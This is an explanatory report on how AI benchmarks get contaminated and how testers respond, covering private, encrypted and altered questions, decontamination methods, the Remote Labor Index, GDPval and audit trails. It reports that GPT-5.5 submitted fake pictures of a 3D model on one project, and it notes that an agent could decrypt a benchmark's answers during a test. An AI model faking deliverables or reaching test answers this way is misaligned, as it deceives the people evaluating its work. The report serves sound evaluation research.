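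In July 2026, Tan and colleagues collected 500 samples in each of 14 categories, including news, fiction, scientific papers and computer code. They tested 80 models; Gemma 4 31B averaged 6.00% and Olmo 3 32B averaged 6.79%. The method needs no answer key that could contain errors, and it works on models straight after pretraining.

Measuring how well a model compresses text requires the probability it assigns to every token, which companies often don't reveal for their commercial models. It also doesn't measure whether a model follows instructions or gives correct advice. Models that compressed technical text better tended to score higher on MMLU, but larger models generally do better on both, so this is weak evidence that the method can show which of two similar checkpoints is better.

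Tan and colleagues acknowledge that a recent publication date doesn't prove a test is free of training data. A news article may repeat an older report, and a new program may include code copied from an old one. The researchers removed near-duplicates from their samples but can't compare them with training data that developers keep secret. A new contest problem may likewise be an old one with different names. Developers may also add recent material during post-training, so the pretraining cutoff date can be misleading.

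Unsolved problems avoid some of these difficulties, because nobody has published an answer for the model to memorise. Burnham told Epoch AI that the hardest part of building its set, FrontierMath: Open Problems, is finding interesting problems whose solutions a program can check. He also reviews every problem himself, which limits how fast the set can grow. Most developers couldn't use such a test to compare early checkpoints, since every checkpoint would probably score zero.

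### Private questions

Benchmark builders can also use the same questions for longer by keeping them secret. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026), a benchmark of grammar and translation in 30 languages, publishes the scores of more than 50 models but only a few example questions, none of which count towards the scores. RWS TrainAI, part of the translation company RWS, holds the other questions.

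Keeping test questions private prevents people from copying them from a public website, but the questions are hard to keep secret. To test a commercial model, the tester usually has to send them to the developer's computers, where the developer could store them and later train on them. Burkert and colleagues mention a proposal that benchmark builders demand a guarantee against this, but a tester would have trouble checking that the developer had honored it.

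Encryption offers weaker protection but takes little effort. Benchmark developers publish the questions in encrypted form with instructions for decrypting them. Programs that collect web pages for training then pick up only unreadable text, while researchers can still run the test. The protection ends when someone posts a readable copy. An agent that can browse the web and write code might also find the file during a test and decrypt it.

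Canary strings, which mark a benchmark's files so that developers can filter them out, are also easy to add and leave the questions readable. But they depend on developers' cooperation and are easily lost when people copy the questions. An unscrupulous developer could also use the string to find test questions to train on.

Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. Outsiders could examine SWE-Bench Pro's public tasks, and OpenAI found that about 30% of them were broken. Nobody outside RWS can do the same for M-GATE's private questions. On M-GATE's grammar test, the best model's verdicts correlated at only 0.36 with the linguists' labels. Professional linguists checked one another's sentences, so the models may be that poor at spotting errors. But the builders also kept the sentences that were hardest for leading models. As with Humanity's Last Exam, this selection can increase the share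 of questions with wrong or disputable answers.

Who holds the test also matters, because a company may have a commercial interest in the ranking. *Benchmarking is Broken* (2025) warns that private tests stay useful only if their owners maintain them in good faith. A benchmark builder can reduce the problem by publishing the method, the scoring program and sample questions, then letting an independent auditor inspect the private questions. Developers then have to trust the auditor as well as the owner, but two parties with different interests have seen the questions.

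### Altered questions

A tester who suspects that a benchmark has leaked can change its questions. Rewording them is easiest, but a model that has memorised an answer may still recognise the question, as happened in Singh's LeakScale experiment. It is better to change a question so that its answer changes too. For example, if a well-known problem is to find the speed of a train that covers 180 km in three hours, the tester can change the distance to 210 km. The correct answer is then 70 km/h, so a model that recalls the original answer of 60 km/h will be wrong.

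Angulo and colleagues recommend choosing how to alter the questions before running the test, and publishing the scores on both the original and altered versions. The changes might include new names and numbers, or an extra, irrelevant sentence. Suppose a model scores 90% on 500 original questions and 80% on 500 altered ones. If the two sets of results are independent, the 10-point difference has a standard error of 2.2 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

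The altered questions could still be harder. Multiplying 17 by 23 takes more work than multiplying 10 by 20, though the method is the same. The tester therefore needs to try the questions on people or on models known not to have seen the originals. A program can generate thousands of arithmetic problems with new numbers, but somebody has to check that each altered legal case or software repair still makes sense. Developers can also train on altered questions once they know which changes to expect.

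### Removing contamination during the test

Researchers have also kept the questions the same and changed how the model answers them. Chai, Yu and Sakuma (2026) compared several such methods in *When Benchmarks Leak*. They trained pairs of models on general instructions and added benchmark questions to the training data for one model in each pair. The other model's score gave them a rough estimate of what the first would have scored without seeing the questions.

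A model first turns each token of a question into a list of numbers called an embedding. Chai and colleagues' own method uses a small network to slightly raise or lower each of these numbers without changing the question's words. They trained the network on 400 other questions from the same benchmark to make the contaminated model's answers resemble those of an earlier version that had seen less of the benchmark.

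The table shows results for Llama 3 8B after it had seen the leaked questions three times. TruthfulQA is a benchmark about common misconceptions. The last column gives the range of accuracy lost on a benchmark that had not leaked.

| Method | Leaked TruthfulQA questions | Leaked MMLU questions | Accuracy lost elsewhere, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model without the leak | 47.4% | 57.6% | – |
| Contaminated model, no correction | 98.6% | 92.1% | – |
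| Have another model rewrite the question | 94.3% | 88.6% | 1.0–1.6 |
| Sample many answers and adjust for memorised ones | 96.6% | 86.4% | 1.2–3.5 |
| Alter the parts of the model linked to memorisation | 81.8% | 69.0% | 5.7–19.0 |
| Bypass the mechanism that combines information across tokens | 59.3% | 70.1% | 10.5–16.1 |
| Adjust the embeddings | 53.6% | 74.1% | 3.1–4.1 |

Rewriting the questions barely lowered the inflated scores. A second model, Mistral 7B, still scored 97.6% on leaked TruthfulQA questions after the rewriting. Adjusting the embeddings worked much better, but Llama 3 still scored 16.5 points too high on the leaked MMLU questions. When Chai and colleagues allowed adjustments ten times as large, the excess fell to 3.2 points, but the accuracy lost elsewhere rose from 4.1 to 10.2 points.

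Some methods lowered scores too far. Altering the parts of another model linked to memorisation reduced its score on leaked MMLU questions from 90.5% to 41.6%, below the 67.0% scored by a version trained without the leak. Chai and colleagues could recognise the overcorrection because they had trained that clean version for comparison. Someone testing a released model has no clean version, so they couldn't tell how much of the drop came from lost ability rather than lost memories.

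Adjusting the embeddings also requires access to the model's parameters and to an earlier, cleaner version of the model, and outsiders have neither for most commercial models. The earlier version doesn't have to be completely clean, since the results hardly changed when up to 30% of the benchmark had leaked into it. But the method makes the newer model behave more like the older one, so it could also hide some of the real improvement a developer wants to measure.

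### Professional work graded by people

Even a benchmark with no leaks may leave out most of what people do at work. To cover more of that work, OpenAI's GDPval uses tasks from 44 occupations, such as preparing a legal document or a sales forecast. Experienced professionals wrote the tasks, and others in the same occupation compare a model's work with a person's without knowing which is which. This combines realistic tasks with expert grading, but it is slow.

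To get results faster, Artificial Analysis runs a version called GDPval-AA, in which a model judge makes the comparisons. Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Claude Fable 5 a rating of 1932 in June. On the second version of the test, Fable 5 scored 1723, the newer Fable 5.1 scored 1853 and Opus 5 scored 1824, according to figures the software company Vellum took from an Anthropic launch announcement. Ratings from two versions of a test aren't comparable, so Fable 5's lower score doesn't mean the model got worse.

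Epoch AI grades models on its own staff's work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. In October 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average against the standards Epoch sets for people. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met Epoch's standard for an employee, including the two at the top of Epoch's index of general capability. Other employers could copy this approach with their own work, though results from one small research organisation may not apply to a hospital or a bank.

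### The Remote Labor Index

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) uses complete projects, most of which clients had already paid someone to do. The researchers recruited 358 freelancers and bought samples of their past work for an average of $41 each. After adding some projects from other sources and doing several rounds of checks, they had 240 projects in 23 kinds of work, including architecture, video production and game development. The projects originally took people a median of 11.5 hours, and some took more than 100. The researchers keep 230 of the projects private and use those for scoring.

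A model receives the client's instructions and files. Three evaluators then compare its work with the freelancer's and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept the model's work as at least equally good. The score is the share of projects that pass. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed rubrics, but a design could meet every item and still look unprofessional.

Each judgment took 11.4 minutes on average, so three judgments on each of 230 projects take about 131 hours. At an assumed $50 an hour, this costs about $6,600 per model, which is affordable for a major release but expensive to repeat for every checkpoint.

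The evaluators agreed with one another 94.4% of the time, but chance alone could produce almost the same rate. Nearly all the early work failed, and two evaluators who each rejected 97% of it at random would agree about 94% of the time. When evaluators compared two models' work and could choose either one or a tie, they agreed 56.9% of the time, compared with 33% if they had guessed at random. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement on whether the work is acceptable to fall as models attempt more complex work, and suggest using more experienced evaluators and giving them more time.

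Scores rose quickly in the first 13 months.

| Date | Model | Projects passed |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 16.1% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | about 21% |
| November 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | about 21% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The July scores come from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, and the November ones from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). With 230 projects, a score of 41.3% has a standard error of about 3.2 points. That is small enough to easily distinguish Fable 5.2 from the two models at 21%, but often too large to distinguish two checkpoints three points apart.

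Part of the rise by July came from better harnesses. A Chinese news report, 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), says the new harness included a second agent that acted as a demanding client. It opened the files, checked them against the instructions and sent the work back for changes. Testers also let Fable 5 spend up to $150 on each project, compared with $50 for the other models, because its tokens cost more. US export controls interrupted its run after 218 of the 240 projects. Even if it had failed the other 22, it would have scored 14.6%, still well ahead of the rest.

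The Center for AI Safety also tried replacing the human evaluators with AI judges. The judges put the models in roughly the right order but overstated GPT-5.5's score nearly threefold. In one project, GPT-5.5 had submitted fake pictures of a 3D model, which an evaluator could discover only by opening the 3D model. A person who looked only at the pictures would have missed it too. Human evaluators have at most 20 minutes per project, so careful fakes could become a serious problem.

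The index contains no projects that involve teamwork or conversation with a client, so a model that passed every project in it might still do badly at that kind of work.

### The 2025 Mathematical Olympiad

The 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad gave evaluators new problems and experienced judges at almost no extra cost. The official judges marked the AI solutions by the same criteria as the contestants' proofs. Burnham wrote for Epoch AI that the process went so smoothly that he had seen few people remark on how unusual it was for a benchmark.

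The Olympiad avoids two common faults of mathematics benchmarks. Its problems are secret until the contest, so models can't have trained on them, and judges mark the whole proof, so a lucky final answer earns little. However, models can train on many years of past problems, so a high mark doesn't prove they can do unfamiliar mathematics.

The contest has only six problems a year, so it can show that a model has reached a certain level but can't reliably rank similar models. A developer also can't ask the judges to mark a new checkpoint every week. Burnham's suggestion of submitting AI work to law reviews and writing contests has the same limitation. It could also overload editors and judges, because a model can write submissions much faster than people can read them.

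### Audit trails

For benchmarks that developers already use, Ganhotra proposes the rule "no leaderboard without an audit trail". An audit trail is a record, accompanying each score, of how people reviewed the tasks, which ones they removed, what the tests require that the instructions leave out, what the testers did about leaks, and how uncertain the score is. If part of the benchmark is cleaner than the rest, the developer also reports the score on that part. For example, a model might score 80% on all 500 tasks but 72% on the 350 that reviewers found sound and unlikely to have leaked.

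Developers already disclose some of this in notes. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5, it marked its SWE-Bench Pro score with an asterisk and noted that laboratories had seen evidence of memorisation. Anthropic added a similar note about Claude Opus 4.7. Ganhotra complains that both companies kept publishing the headline scores.

Ganhotra wants internal benchmarks to meet the same standard. OpenAI reported scores of 73.1% for GPT-5.5 and 68.5% for GPT-5.4 on its internal Expert-SWE benchmark, but it didn't describe the tasks or how it had checked them. Without the number of tasks, readers can't tell whether chance could explain the 4.6-point gain. If the two models' results are independent, the standard error of the difference is about 4.5 points with 200 tasks and about 1.4 points with 2,000.

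A company could publish this information without revealing its tasks. It could state how many tasks there are, who wrote and reviewed them, how many the reviewers rejected, and whether any came from code in the training data. Readers would still have to trust the company's account unless an outside auditor had seen the tasks.

A full review also takes people a long time, so researchers are trying to automate part of it. Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, use AI agents to look for faults in individual tasks, such as software that a task needs but its instructions don't mention. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) describes an audit that needs only the list of tasks each model passed and failed. On SWE-bench Verified, the audit examined 29 pairs of leading models and could not distinguish the two in any pair. A company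 could run the same check on an internal benchmark before using it to choose between models.

Automated searches can produce false alarms, so people still have to check the results. *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* (2026) searched the web for 20 tasks from a small version of SWE-bench Verified, using each task's identifier and a distinctive phrase from its description. The researchers treated a match only as a lead until one of them had examined the original page, and they recorded the answer as unknown where evidence was missing.

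Angulo and colleagues also accept "unknown" as an answer on the form they propose for each test run. The tester records what kinds of questions the test included, how much effort the model was allowed, what they did about each type of contamination, and whether the score held up on newly generated questions. Recording the effort allowed matters for tests like the Remote Labor Index, where the spending limits let Fable 5 spend three times as much per project as its rivals.

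Two people outside the design team examined 41 documents, including papers and material from seven organisations, to see how much developers and researchers already disclose. Only 13% reported how much effort the model could spend, and none addressed all five types of contamination. These figures are uncertain because the reviewers often disagreed, with a median agreement of 0.21, where 0 is the level expected by chance. They disagreed mostly about when a question on the form applied, so the form needs clearer rules before readers can use it to compare scores from different companies.
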